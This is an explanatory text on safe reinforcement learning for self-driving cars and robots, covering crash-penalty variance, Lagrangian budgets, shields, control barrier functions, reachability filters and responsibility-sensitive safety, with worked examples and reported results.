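A new policy crashes constantly, so a large penalty for crashing teaches it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. This addresses the start of training, but a different problem arises by the end, when the car drives well and crashes are rare.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, analysed this case. Suppose the car is learning to overtake. An accident scores −*r*, and every other attempt scores between −1 and 1. If accidents happen with probability *p*, they lower the average score by *pr*. When *pr* is tiny, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes can score higher on average than a careful one. So *r* has to be much larger than a billion to keep accidents to one in a billion.

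The trouble is that such a penalty makes the returns vary enormously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that their variance, a measure of how widely they scatter, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2$$

where the approximation holds for rare accidents with a penalty of at least 1/*p*.

On the 10 km trips from earlier, one crash per 800,000 km means one crash in 80,000 trips. With a penalty of 800,000 points, *pr*² is 8 million, so estimating the policy's average return with a standard error of 1 point would take about 8 million trips, or 80 million kilometres. With the original penalty of 100 points, crashes at the same rate would add only 0.125 to the variance.

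Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the return of the trips in which the car took it. A batch of 1,000 trips has only about a 1% chance of including a crash, so the car learns nothing about crashes from most batches. When a crash occurs, its score of nearly −800,000 outweighs everything else in the batch and counts against every action on that trip, including the harmless ones.

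A smaller penalty would stop crashes from disturbing what the car learns about speed and comfort, but the car would still learn little about crashes because they would remain rare.

A standard way to reduce variance is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, from each score. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this wouldn't be enough here, because estimates of the baseline would vary just as much. They add that, whichever learning algorithm a car uses, it needs on average at least 1/*p* attempts before it has an accident to learn from.

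That last limit applies only if the car meets dangerous situations at their natural rate. In a simulator, engineers can make these situations more common and then correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose a cyclist swerves in one pass out of 100,000, and every swerve leads to a crash with a penalty of 800,000 points. Engineers could simulate a swerve in one pass out of ten and divide the penalty by 10,000. The average penalty per pass stays the same, but each simulated crash carries a penalty of 80 points, and the *pr*² term falls from 6.4 million to 640.

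This answers the variance argument well when engineers know the hazard and how often it occurs. If cyclists swerve ten times as often as the engineers assume, the car will give swerves only a tenth of the weight they should have. No correction helps with a hazard that the simulator never produces.

Self-play can expose a policy to some dangerous situations without anyone listing them. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a policy trained this way learned to slow down behind a braking car and steer around it once it had stopped. A policy trained only to imitate driving had too few such examples to learn the response. Gigaflow trained on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, enough to include many rare events. But *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests such policies in unfamiliar traffic and finds that more self-play alone is not enough.

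### Learned desires and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the hard limits should be outside the learning system. They divide the policy into two parts:

$$\pi_\theta = \pi^{(T)} \circ \pi_\theta^{(D)}$$

The learned part, $\pi_\theta^{(D)}$, maps the situation to "desires", which are a target speed, a position across the lanes and a label for whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep a distance from each nearby vehicle. The second part, $\pi^{(T)}$, is a planner that does not learn. It turns the desires into a cost function and searches for the path over the next second that minimizes it while meeting fixed constraints. For example, the path must stay on the road and not come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

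They demonstrated this on a double merge, where cars join from both sides and some need to cross over before the road divides again. If the learned part decides to give way to a car, the planner adds a penalty to any path that reaches the crossing point less than half a second after that car. Weights still determine how the planner balances this penalty against speed and lane position, but they only rank the paths that meet the constraints, so a faster merge cannot make up for breaking them.

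The split also addresses the variance problem. If the planner rejects paths that lead to accidents, the learned part doesn't need an enormous penalty for them, so its rewards can stay small. It can focus on choices such as which car to let in and how smoothly to merge. In the demonstration, the learned part first imitated human drivers and then improved through self-play.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call their test a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. They report no crash rates. Their claim that the constraints guarantee safety also depends on accurate predictions. If the planner expects a car to stay in its lane and the car swerves, a path that met every constraint can still end in a collision. The following year, the same researchers proposed responsibility-sensitive safety, which calculates safe distances from worst-case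 assumptions about how vehicles accelerate and brake.

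## What does constrained optimisation guarantee?

Engineers who cannot work out how large a penalty should be can set a budget instead and let training find the penalty. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected reward, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected cost and *d* for the budget. The usual way to solve the resulting constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the Lagrangian method, which combines all three in one formula:

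$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

We can picture an opponent who sees the policy and then picks the trade-off weight λ that makes *L* as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push *L* towards minus infinity by raising λ. If it is under budget, any λ above zero would raise *L*, so the opponent picks zero, leaving only the reward. The policy with the highest *L* against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest reward among those that meet the budget.

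Training approximates the opponent with small steps. It improves the policy for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, measures the average cost, and then changes the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

Here α is a step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds the budget and falls otherwise.

In the made-up example from the first section, trajectory A saves 30 seconds but spends 6 seconds too close to the car ahead, B saves 20 and spends 2, and C saves 5 and spends none. Suppose the budget for time spent too close is 3 seconds, λ starts at 2, α is 0.2, and the policy adapts fully after each change in λ.

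| Update | Weight before | Best trajectory | Cost against budget | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | A | 3 seconds over | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.6 | B | 1 second under | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | A | 3 seconds over | 3.0 |

The car then chooses B three times in a row while the weight falls back to 2.4, and the cycle repeats. Over a full cycle the car drives A one time in four, so the average is exactly 3 seconds. But the weight never settles, and an engineer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a car that drives A on every trip and uses twice the budget.

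Real policies change more gradually, but Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* that updating the weight tends to cause large oscillations. With small steps, the weight can instead change too slowly. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot arm, uses a budget of 0.2 and a step size α of 0.05. The cost cannot exceed 1, so one update raises the weight by at most 0.04. Training makes only 20 to 100 policy updates, so the starting weight still matters. On one task, the arm succeeded without touching the obstacle in 38% of runs with a starting weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

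### Staying within budget at every update

Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to meet the budget at each update instead of approaching it over many. Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, set out the calculation. With *x* for the change in the network's parameters, each update solves

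$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad e + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,x^\top H x \le \delta$$

The vectors *g* and *b* give the slopes of the reward and the cost, and *e* is how far the current policy exceeds its budget. These slopes are accurate only near the current policy, so the last condition keeps the new policy's behaviour close to the current one's, within what researchers call a trust region.

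Sometimes no permitted step would bring the policy within budget, for example when it is 0.4 over and the largest permitted step would lower the cost by only 0.3. The method then ignores the reward and takes the step that lowers the cost most. The slopes are also estimates, so an update that seems to meet the budget may still exceed it.

Wen and colleagues note that a car can trigger this recovery step just by starting in a dangerous place, even if its policy is good elsewhere, and that this slows training. They run several simulated cars in parallel and update the policy using only those for which a qualifying step exists. They describe the result as approximately rather than strictly safe.

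### Is a budget only a penalty with the right weight?

In the example, it nearly is. At a weight of 2.5, *L* equals 22.5 for both A and B, which is the number of seconds the best mixture of the two saves. Every finite CMDP with a policy that meets its budget has a weight like this, because mixing policies mixes their average rewards and costs in the same proportions. Mathematicians call this strong duality. The weight gives the right value, but Szepesvári showed that it does not single out the right policy.

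The right weight also depends on what the car has learned to do. Suppose it learns trajectory D during training, which saves 40 seconds but spends 3.1 seconds too close. With a fixed weight of 2.5, D scores 32.25 while A and B each score 15, so the car would drive D on every trip and exceed the budget. The Lagrangian method would raise the weight to about 11.3, where D ties with C. However, it can adjust the weight only during training, so nothing corrects the policy if the traffic changes afterwards.

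Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward makes that policy the best. They also show that no single reward ranks all policies as a budget does, except in trivial cases, such as a budget that every policy meets. The ranking matters because training rarely finds the best policy, so the choice is among imperfect ones.

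Under the budget, trajectory B ranks first, because it saves more time than C and both are within the limit, and D ranks last because it exceeds the limit. No single weight gives this ranking, because the weight would have to be more than 11.3 to put C above D and less than 7.5 to put B above C. Skalse and Abate prove that if weighting the objectives fails in this way, no other reward based on the current state and action can succeed.

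*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that such rewards cannot express some requirements, even without a budget. One example is a task in which a character on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. Similarly, a delivery robot that passes people in two corridors on every trip might be allowed to keep left or right, as long as it uses the same side in both.

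Suppose keeping left in both corridors and keeping right in both earn equal scores, and nothing scores higher. The two mixed choices, left-right and right-left, use the same four rewards between them, so their scores add up to the same total. Since neither can score higher than the consistent choices, both must score as high, and the robot has no reason to be consistent. A limit on average costs doesn't solve this either, because a robot that keeps left on half its trips and right on the others has the same averages in each corridor as one that tosses a coin in each corridor. The engineer can solve the problem by adding the side used in the first corridor to the robot's state.

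### What an average leaves out

Suppose a car gets 1 penalty point for each second inside the minimum gap and 1,000 for a severe collision. One policy intrudes slightly, for one second, on every trip. Another has a severe collision on one trip in 1,000 and keeps its distance on the rest. Both average 1 point per trip, so both satisfy a constraint that caps the average at 1. In a test of 100 trips, the policy that causes collisions has about a 90% chance of showing no violations, while the other violates the minimum gap on every trip.

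The standard formula also discounts costs, as it does rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 500 steps into a trip counts less than 1% as much as the same collision at the start.

A budget of zero is a hard constraint if costs are never negative, because their average can then be zero only if the chance of any cost is zero. Zhang and colleagues set a budget of zero in their study of multi-lane driving, but their cost is above zero whenever another vehicle is directly ahead within 50 metres, so no policy could meet the budget in ordinary traffic.

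Their method uses a fixed weight of 1 and looks for a compromise when the updates for reward and safety pull in opposite directions. They report "near-zero" violations in simulation, and their training curves show fewer collisions than when the same algorithm runs without the compromise. This is an experimental result, which the zero in the formula does not guarantee.

### Household robots with a budget

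*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls a simulated household robot. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one, which meant doing both. The homes contained hazards such as narrow corners, fragile items and active stovetops, and each violation counted as 1 point. The researchers compared the resulting model with FLaRe, which trains a VLA only to succeed, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations.

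| Task | FLaRe: success, cost per run | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetch | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total cost was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and it succeeded slightly more often. It also succeeded more often than any policy trained with a fixed penalty that met the same budget. Its highest cost in any run was one thirty-fifth of FLaRe's, although a budget on average cost does not require the worst runs to improve.

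But SafeVLA averaged about eight violations each time it fetched an object. The budget permits some violations because Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, or about 2.3 points per run for finding objects. The budget is therefore a target for improving on another robot, and is a poor guide to how much damage a household would tolerate.

Even this budget held only in familiar surroundings. When the researchers changed the colours, lighting or materials, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, above the budget in every test. The same algorithm averaged 5.0 when it was trained in single rooms without the special hazards. The researchers also ran a pick-up task on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no failure counts.

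### A budget on predicted contact

SafeDojo trains its robot arm on generated video to avoid risky practice. One network predicts what the camera would see if the arm made a proposed movement, and a second, trained on examples, estimates the chance of contact at each step. The cost is the average of the 16 highest estimates, with a limit of 0.2. The final policy's cost averaged 0.10, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that the arm meets its constraint in actual use.

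In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target, the arm completed the task without contact in 53% of runs, compared with 45% for an arm trained with SafeVLA's method. Most of the gain came from finishing more tasks, because collision rates were similar: averaged over the 16 tasks in *SafeDojo*, the arm hit the obstacle in 27% of runs, compared with 29% for SafeVLA. When obstacles were in positions absent from training, the two methods succeeded without contact almost equally often, in 49.6% and 49.5% of runs.

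The difference was larger on real Franka arms. In 50 trials, SafeDojo completed 38 tasks, three of them with contact, while SafeVLA completed 20, two of them with contact. The contact counts exclude failed attempts. The training labels record only whether the arm touched the obstacle, so a light brush counts as much as a hard blow.

### Judging each situation instead of the total

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that a penalty on average cost makes a robot too cautious in some situations while still letting it break limits in others. They train a network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state:

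$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

The safety margin ℓ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Because the formula uses the lowest margin over time instead of the sum, clearance later cannot make up for a collision now. If *V* is negative, every available policy eventually leads to a violation.

ShieldVLA uses this estimate only in training. If the network predicts that the robot can still stay safe after its chosen action, the update improves only the reward; otherwise, it improves only safety. A vision-language model supplies the margins by scoring each camera frame for hazards such as nearby obstacles.

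Tayal and Nambi tested the method in five simulated environments. They counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation.

| Environment | SafeVLA: success, cost per run | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulated car | 22%, 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
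| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

ShieldVLA's success rate was 13 percentage points higher on average. Tayal and Nambi report 57% lower cost on average, but their five results give an average reduction of 47%, or 55% if the costs are pooled. The robots still broke limits in every environment, and none of the tests used a real machine.

A further test on the wheeled robot separated the effects of the method's two parts. When the researchers used the network that estimates danger as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty, the safety cost was 7.8 and the success rate was 33%. Switching between reward and safety instead lowered the cost only to 6.9 but raised the success rate to 54%. Most of the reduction from SafeVLA's cost of 14.6 therefore came from the better danger signal, while the switching mainly helped the robot finish its tasks.

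### Driving with a budget

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar pattern on simulated roads with randomly placed accidents. They counted 1 point for each collision or lane departure, whether the car clipped a cone or hit another vehicle at speed. A policy trained only for reward reached its destination on 71% of trips and averaged 15.3 points per trip. The Lagrangian method cut the average to 2.6 points, but the car arrived on only 63% of trips. Combining it with a trust region cut the average to 1.6 points, but arrivals fell to 27%.

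Hu and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost provides safety only after training has converged, which is a serious problem if the car learns on real roads. Their method adds a penalty when a network predicts that the car will enter a dangerous state within five steps. With this method, the car reached its destination on 91% of trips, at a cost of 1.3. In separate tests, the cost was as low as 0.02 on entry ramps but 0.88 on roundabouts, where some collisions happened while the car waited to give way.

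Hu and colleagues use these predictions to shape the policy, much as ShieldVLA does. Neither method separately checks the finished policy's actions. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a filter after training, because its researchers consider reward penalties too soft to enforce a physical limit.

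## How do shields stop an unsafe action at run time?

A shield, or safety filter, has three parts: a monitor that measures how close the machine is to danger, a fallback policy that can keep it safe, and a rule for when the fallback takes over (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). The main policy can be a network that nobody fully understands, because engineers only have to analyse the filter and how the machine moves.

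A shield has to step in before harm becomes unavoidable, and shields differ mainly in how engineers work out the last safe moment to act.

### A shield computed from a written rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts with a rule in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. A rule can be as short as "always not COLLIDE", the example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The 2017 paper's rule is for a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A policy learns when to open the inlet valve so that the heater uses little energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

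The shield also needs a model of the tank, but a rough one that leaves out the heater is enough. In this model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out.

A program turns the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. Each second, one player picks any flow the model allows, and the other picks the valve's position. The program finds every state from which the valve player can obey the rule forever, whatever flows the other player picks. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

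The shield stops the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in. A shield that looked only one second ahead would let the policy open the valve at 97 litres, and would then have to break either the three-second requirement or the limit on the water level.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some sequence of flows in the model could then break the rule. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Replacement works even with a policy that has finished training.

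### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

Control barrier functions do a similar job for machines that move continuously. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*, engineers choose a function *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which *h* changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So *h* may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

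Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, then *h* is the spare distance, *d* − 0.5. A simple choice for α is to multiply *h* by 2 per second. The robot's closing speed *v* must then satisfy *v* ≤ 2(*d* − 0.5).

| Distance from the person | Spare distance | Highest closing speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m | 3.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s |
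| 0.6 m | 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 m | −0.1 m | −0.2 m/s (it must back away) |

A robot that starts at 1.0 m and always approaches as fast as the rule allows is 0.57 m away after one second and 0.51 m away after two. It never reaches 0.5 m. The last row is useful in practice because sensor noise or a modelling error can put a robot closer than 0.5 m, and the same rule then brings it back.

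The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program:

$$\min_u\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here *x* is the robot's state and *u* is the action. Suppose the robot is 0.6 m from the person, and the policy proposes moving towards them at 0.5 m/s and sideways at 0.3 m/s. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The calculation does not include the reward a faster approach would earn.

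This rule assumes the robot can change speed instantly. At 2.0 m it permits 3.0 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 4.5 m to stop from that speed. To allow for weak brakes, Ames and colleagues pick an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define *h* as the smallest spare distance the robot would have if it began that manoeuvre now. For this robot, *h* becomes *d* − 0.5 − *v*²/2, which permits at most 1.7 m/s at 2.0 m.

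For a car following another, Ames and colleagues set *h* to the gap between them minus the distance the following car would cover in a minimum time at its current speed. The gap is a barrier that the calculation must respect, so it may relax the driver's chosen speed, which is a soft goal. They demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. Engineers have since used barrier functions on much faster machines, including the VISTA F-16 jet (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

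### Working backwards from the crash

With a barrier function, someone has to find a suitable *h*. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one instead. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a game between the machine's controls and a disturbance, such as wind or another vehicle, that always takes its worst possible value. The calculation starts from the failure states and works backwards in time to find

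$$V(x) = \max_{\text{control}}\; \min_{\text{disturbance}}\; \min_{t}\; \ell(x_t)$$

where ℓ is the safety margin, as in ShieldVLA's formula, and is zero or negative in a failure state. States where *V* is zero or less form the backward reachable tube, from which the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the machine does. The same calculation gives the best evasive action, so a filter can leave the policy alone while *V* is well above zero and apply that action when *V* gets close to it.

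A robot 1.0 m from a person and approaching at 1.2 m/s has not broken the 0.5 m limit. But if it brakes at 1 m/s², it needs 0.72 m to stop and has only 0.5 m left before the limit, so it is already inside the tube. If the floor might be slippery enough to halve its braking, a robot at the same distance moving at 1.0 m/s is also inside, because it could need 1.0 m to stop.

The drawback is the size of the calculation, which covers a grid of all possible states. With 31 points for each variable, four variables give about 920,000 grid cells. A seven-joint arm has 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so it would need more than 10²⁰ cells.

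Engineers have therefore usually computed the tube in advance, which takes minutes or hours, and then looked up the answers while the machine moved. Those answers may be wrong if the wind or the obstacles change. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) recomputes the whole tube while the machine is running. One workstation graphics card did this 112 times a second for a problem with three variables and 61 times a second for one with four. An embedded computer did it 66 times a second with three variables. That is fast enough for a simple model of a car or a drone, but not for a whole robot arm.

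### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simpler controller when danger is near. Engineers prove that the simple controller keeps the machine safe starting from any state in which the switch can happen. They don't have to model the complex controller, which could be a neural network of any size.

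Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023) apply this to cars in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*. Their decision module uses the safe distance defined by responsibility-sensitive safety, and the simple controller brakes when the gap is about to fall below that distance. The complex controller takes over again only once the gap exceeds the safe distance by some margin.

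A fallback can also have its own fallback. When a car has to pull over, the preferred fallback takes it to a chosen stopping place, but its proof assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a second fallback takes over and only avoids a collision, without trying to reach the stopping place. Its guarantee is weaker but holds in more situations.

### An early driving test

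*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) compared a shield with a collision penalty. A simulated car had to turn left at a junction without signals, choosing at each step to accelerate, hold its speed or brake at one of two levels. For each choice, the researchers calculated the car's chance of finishing the turn without a collision if it drove as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permitted choices with a chance above 99.99%. If no choice met that threshold, the car took the safest one.

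They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy.

| Other road users | Penalty: collision rate, time steps | Shield: collision rate, time steps |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.00%, 17.2 |
| One car | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.00%, 22.4 |
| A car and a pedestrian | 0.96%, 22.2 | 0.00%, 28.5 |

With both another car and a pedestrian present, the shielded car took 28% longer and had no collisions. Adjusting the penalty could not match this. A penalty of 1.5 points gave the safest policy that still crossed in a reasonable time, and a penalty of 5 points left the car parked. The shield prevented collisions even when the car chose at random from the permitted actions, though crossing then took three times as long.

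These simulations can't show that the car would be safe on real roads. No collisions in 10,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and the simulated road users behaved as the shield's model assumed. The threshold is also lenient. If a car made one such turn per kilometre, a risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean a collision every 10,000 km, compared with Knox and colleagues' estimate of one per 75,000 km for 16- and 17-year-old drivers. The calculation also assumes the safest driving after each choice, so a policy that takes a small permitted risk at several steps can exceed 1 in 10,000 overall.

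### Filters for robots that follow instructions

*VLSA* uses a control barrier function to filter the movements of a VLA called π0.5. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. Other software locates this object with depth cameras and fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's gripper, apart from the first.

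In 1,600 simulated runs, an obstacle stood either next to the target or in the arm's path.

| Movements the model controls | π0.5 alone: no collision, task completed | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7%, 50.9% | 77.9%, 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1%, 57.8% | 68.9%, 67.5% |

Here a task counts as completed even if the arm hit something on the way. The filter raised the completion rate because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then hid the target. But on long tasks where the model also controlled rotation, the completion rate fell from 54% to 46% with the filter. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the control cycle.

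That figure leaves out the time needed to recognise the obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, note that vision-language models are too slow to run at every step, so filters like this one usually identify obstacles only once, at the start. If an obstacle then moves, the filter keeps the arm away from the obstacle's original position instead of its current one.

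Their alternative uses the VLA's attention, the numbers inside the network that set how much each part of the image contributes to the next movement. They found that one attention head, a small component of π0.5, reliably picks out the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter treats everything else as an obstacle and updates the objects' positions 20 times a second.

The comparison filter had the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. The results are averages over four groups of simulated tasks.

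| | Fixed obstacles: completed, collided, completed without collision | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 56%, 82%, 16% | 69%, 76%, 21% |
| Position found once | 70%, 21%, 59% | 64%, 71%, 26% |
| Attention-guided filter | 69%, 27%, 57% | 69%, 27%, 56% |

When obstacles moved, the filter with outdated positions barely helped, while the attention-guided filter did about as well as before. However, the attention-guided filter's updates added 49.3 milliseconds per step, nearly all of the 50 available at 20 steps a second. That was on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, so a robot with a weaker computer would need faster recognition software or a slower control cycle.

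### What the guarantee assumes

Control barrier functions come with a mathematical proof, yet the arm in *VLSA* still had collisions in 22% of runs when the model controlled position only. The proof holds only if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. *VLSA* attributes most of the remaining collisions to perception errors, such as naming the wrong object or underestimating its size. Its filter also covers only the gripper, so the arm's elbow can still hit things. Park and colleagues' method has the same gap, and they describe their calculation as a practical safety margin, not a formal certificate.

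A wrong model similarly undermines the proof. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any flow outside the model counts as a win for the valve player, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. If the pipe let in 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres in three seconds and overflow the tank, even though the shield worked as designed.

The proof also requires that a safe action always exists. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. At a distance of 0.6 m, the barrier rule requires the robot to back away at 0.8 m/s or more. If it can reverse at no more than 0.5 m/s, no action satisfies the rule. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop when its calculation has no solution, but in this example a robot that stops will soon be less than 0.5 m from the person. *FAITH* (2026) reports both the share of safe runs and the peak harm in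 failed ones, which is a sensible way to judge a filter in cases like this.

Finally, these filters can prevent only hazards that engineers have defined in terms the filter can measure, which for robot arms usually means distances. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of handing a knife to a child and putting a petrol can on a lit stove, both of which a filter that keeps ellipsoids apart would permit. Its method detects dangerous concepts in the VLA's internal signals and weakens them. This cut the success rate of attempts to make robots do harmful things by more than 70%, but it can't guarantee that a robot will never take a particular action.

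### Over-caution and deadlock

A shield plans for the worst case in its model, so a more pessimistic model makes the machine more cautious. If the engineers had allowed for an inflow of 3 litres a second, the shield would have blocked the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. Bouton and colleagues point out that a strict constraint may rule out every action when the surroundings are very uncertain, so they allow a small probability of collision.

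Robot arms pose an additional problem because they have to touch the object they are picking up. When the attention signal is unclear, Park and colleagues' filter treats every object as an obstacle, including the target. On one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the filter lowered the share of tasks completed from 86.5% to 66.5% but raised the share completed without a collision from 14.5% to 54.5%. Most of the tasks the arm no longer completed were therefore probably ones in which it would have hit something.

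A filter can also stop a machine permanently. Suppose the person stands directly between the robot and its destination. The policy proposes moving straight ahead, and the filter reduces the speed to zero as the robot nears 0.5 m from the person. Since the policy never proposes moving sideways, the robot stays there safely but never reaches its destination. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) calls such a stopping point an undesirable equilibrium. To remove it, the paper combines barrier functions with another method of steering around obstacles.

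*Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) reviews earlier remedies. One makes the stopping points unstable so that a small disturbance frees the robot, but the robot may then oscillate and is still not guaranteed to reach its goal. More recent methods add logic that commits the robot to one way around the obstacle.

Two robots can block each other in the same way. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), the program detects pairs of robots whose headings have stayed similar for a set time. It then commands them to turn away from each other for 100 time steps, and also passes these commands through the safety filter. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) tries to prevent the deadlock by linking the robots' barrier functions.

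### Policies that come to depend on the filter

If a shield corrects every unsafe action during training, the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score a corrected action. The policy can receive the reward earned by the safe replacement, but then nothing discourages it from proposing the unsafe action. Or it can receive a penalty, which discourages unsafe proposals. Neither method guarantees that the policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

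*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compared several kinds of filter and concluded that training a policy with any of them risks making it dependent on the filter. Policies learned best with simplex filters, which switch between two controllers.

Part of the trouble is that a filter can correct very different proposals to the same action. At 0.6 m from a person, the barrier filter reduces proposed approach speeds of 0.3 m/s and 3 m/s to 0.2 m/s. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn that one was much worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing and studies penalties as a remedy. A penalty based on the size of the correction would distinguish the two proposals, because the filter removes 0.1 m/s from the first and 2.8 m/s from the second.

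Adding a filter only after training avoids this dependence, but the filter's corrections can make the robot fail its task. VLSA's filter sometimes lifted the arm over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the model's training data. The arm avoided the collision but then moved erratically and failed to finish the task.

Training with the filter in place can reduce this mismatch. *FAITH* reports that a policy trained without the filter earned less reward, because it had not adapted to the corrections, and tended to propose more unsafe actions. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) also trains a policy to imitate the corrected actions, so that the filter has less to correct. The filter still has to stay on, because the guarantee covers only actions that have passed through it.

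## How does responsibility-sensitive safety turn careful driving into rules?

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't always avoid a crash. If the driver alongside steers into it, it may have nowhere to go, and the only way to eliminate that risk is not to drive. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) therefore asks only that the car should never cause an accident and should leave enough room to make up for other people's reasonable mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published the model at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

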